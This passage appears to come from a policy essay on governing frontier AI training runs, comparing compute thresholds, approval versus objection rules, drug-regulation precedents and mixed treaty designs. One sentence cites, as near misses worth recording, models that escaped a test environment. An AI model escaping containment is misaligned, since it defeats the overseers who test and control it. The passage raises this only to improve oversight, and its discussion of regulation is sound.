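A company that expects review to cost it $200 million has a reason to spend almost that much to avoid it. The obvious way is to split a run. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe other ways, which depend on how the law defines training compute. For example, the definition might leave out compute used to generate synthetic training data, compute used in failed attempts, or a small new model whose design came from a large model already under review.

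Drafters can settle each of these questions, but companies would look for gaps in the answers, and regulators would have to spend scarce staff time auditing the companies. Companies gain more from finding a gap when the rule above the threshold is stricter. If approval takes a year and an objection period takes 60 days, companies will try much harder to avoid the approval rule than the objection rule.

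A company can also fall below the threshold without trying to. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its strength came from a training method that taught it to reason about a question before answering.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to a whole company once its yearly spending on AI research, or yearly use of compute, passed a set level. Such a company could not escape review by splitting a run. It might still move work to a subsidiary or a partner, so the law would have to count the companies' spending and compute together.

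### Mistakes that people notice

Officials have more reason to fear a mistake that others can trace to them. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, an FDA scientist, David Graham, suggested that it had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2003. The FDA's critics blame its slowness in approving beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, for more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting point out that this estimate had no rigorous statistical basis and that nobody they knew of had replicated it. Deaths from a drug's absence are much harder to count than deaths from a drug on the market, which leave medical records. Carpenter and Ting left mistaken rejections out of their own statistical analysis because it would be almost impossible to know which drugs every country had wrongly rejected.

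The same imbalance would make an AI reviewer more cautious, but years without an accident could make it less so. If the reviewer approves twenty runs a year and each has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of a disaster within ten years is only about 18%. Officials could therefore approve 200 runs without visible harm and conclude that they had been too cautious, even if the risk was as large as they had first thought. Recording near misses, such as attempted thefts or models that escaped a test environment, would give them better evidence than waiting for a catastrophe.

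### Who prefers which design?

People who want explicit approval often argue that one mistake may be irreversible. In chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre warns that a powerful system is very hard to roll back once its developer has deployed it and others have built similar ones. Because of this, and because of the risk of theft and the pressure to use an expensive model, he calls "developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe" dangerous.

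This is a good argument against letting a frontier run start just because nobody has read the file, but a weaker one for approval, because a reviewer who cannot recognise danger before training will sometimes approve a run that leads to catastrophe. Aguirre and MIRI both seem to accept this, since neither relies on approval alone for the largest runs. Aguirre would put a hard limit on the compute behind any AI output, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and MIRI's draft bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

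Others fear that a gatekeeper would stall useful work. Drug regulation offers some evidence for this, including Peltzman's disputed estimate that the 1962 drug amendments left consumers worse off overall. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a compute threshold will catch more and more companies as computing gets cheaper, which would distract regulators from the most serious risks and make it harder for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

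A gatekeeper might also favour established companies. In Carpenter and Ting's model, when firms file after little testing, mistaken rejections fall mainly on smaller firms and mistaken approvals mainly benefit larger ones. After long testing, the pattern reverses. Favouritism towards large firms matters less at the frontier than it does for drugs, because companies that can buy 100,000 chips can also pay for lawyers. It would matter much more for the universities and small companies that MIRI's lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would cover.

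Governments may also favour some companies over others. Lancieri argues in *AI regulation* that discussions of ideal AI rules have overlooked how countries and companies use regulation to protect their own interests. A council member might try to block a foreign company's run to give a company at home time to catch up. This is harder under an objection rule that requires reasons and a large majority than under an approval rule that lets a few members block a run by withholding their votes.

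#### What would states accept?

Governments have accepted consent rules as well as objection rules, although some people think they would accept only a power to object. The 188 parties to the Basel Convention have accepted its written-consent rule, perhaps partly because each government gives or withholds consent for waste entering its own territory. A power to object leaves a government's own companies free to start unless others organise against them, and the European Union and the OECD have used such rules for decades.

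A powerful state may therefore care more about who votes than about whether silence counts as consent. The United States might prefer an approval rule that makes it one of two states whose consent is required, as in MIRI's draft, to an objection rule that lets ten other governments stop an American run. Smaller states would probably prefer the objection rule, since the draft doesn't require their consent.

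MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft straight away. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking AI chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits that each can verify, and other countries would join. MIRI responds to the objection that states lack the political will by saying that this is often true "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change it.

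Negotiators can't plan around a crisis, though MIRI may be right that one would change minds. A power to object could be an intermediate step between notification and binding limits. Governments that already receive notice of each run would need to add only a waiting period and a vote. The bodies involved would also learn how long a review takes, which would help drafters set realistic deadlines if governments later agreed to require approval.

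### Mixed designs

A treaty could treat silence as consent for smaller runs and require explicit approval for larger ones. *Article IV* treats silence as consent for smaller runs but bans most larger ones. Aguirre proposes licences whose requirements rise with a system's capability, from notification to numerical safety guarantees before development begins. He also suggests that international agencies might review the safety cases.

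Smaller runs should get the easier rule because the reviewer has limited time, not because waiting costs too much. If a university's 16 chips stood idle for 60 days, the loss would be about $46,000. With *q* at 50% and *H* at $1 trillion, waiting would be worth that cost even if the chance of danger were only one in ten million. But a body that can finish four files a month will usually prevent more harm by reading four frontier plans than four of several thousand university projects. It could also examine a random tenth of the smaller files, so that developers could not be sure which ones it would skip.

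This arrangement gives companies a strong incentive to keep runs just below the approval threshold. Adding up a company's related runs over a year would help. The treaty could also let the reviewer move a smaller run into the approval group during the objection period if the run used an unfamiliar training method. That power would need a limit, such as requiring a written reason and a second official's agreement. Otherwise, the reviewer could use it on every file it had no time to read.

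Automatic approval for minor changes would also save time. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's plan for national regulators, would require a licence to train a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need a licence too, but would get it automatically unless they significantly upgraded the model's capabilities. But somebody has to judge whether an upgrade is significant, and the developer may not know until it has made the change.

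*Article IV* handles this better for changes during a run. The agency approves a list of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports each one when making it. The list might include restarting from a checkpoint after a chip fails. It should not include a new way of training the model to reason, even if the change uses little compute, because o1-mini showed how much such a method can add to a model's abilities.

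Another kind of mixed design starts with a small test. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies the release of AI systems when developers are more optimistic than society about the risks. In their model, the regulator's best policy is either to allow immediate release or to require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. It does not need to know the developer's private beliefs to do this, but it would need to know them for a tax on expected harm to work properly.

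For training, the equivalent is a small run before the full one, as in the comparison with drug trials. But Guerreiro and colleagues' result depends on being able to reverse a release. A larger trial is also more likely to reveal the harm, but it exposes more people to it. Similarly, a reviewer would learn much more from a model trained with half the planned compute than from one trained with a hundredth, but the larger model would itself be worth stealing.

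*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares authorisation in advance with later withdrawal and with liability for harm, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. This is reasonable for products that a regulator can take off the market, and for small training runs whose models could do little damage if they leaked. A lenient first decision is much harder to defend for a frontier run, because a stolen frontier model cannot be withdrawn.
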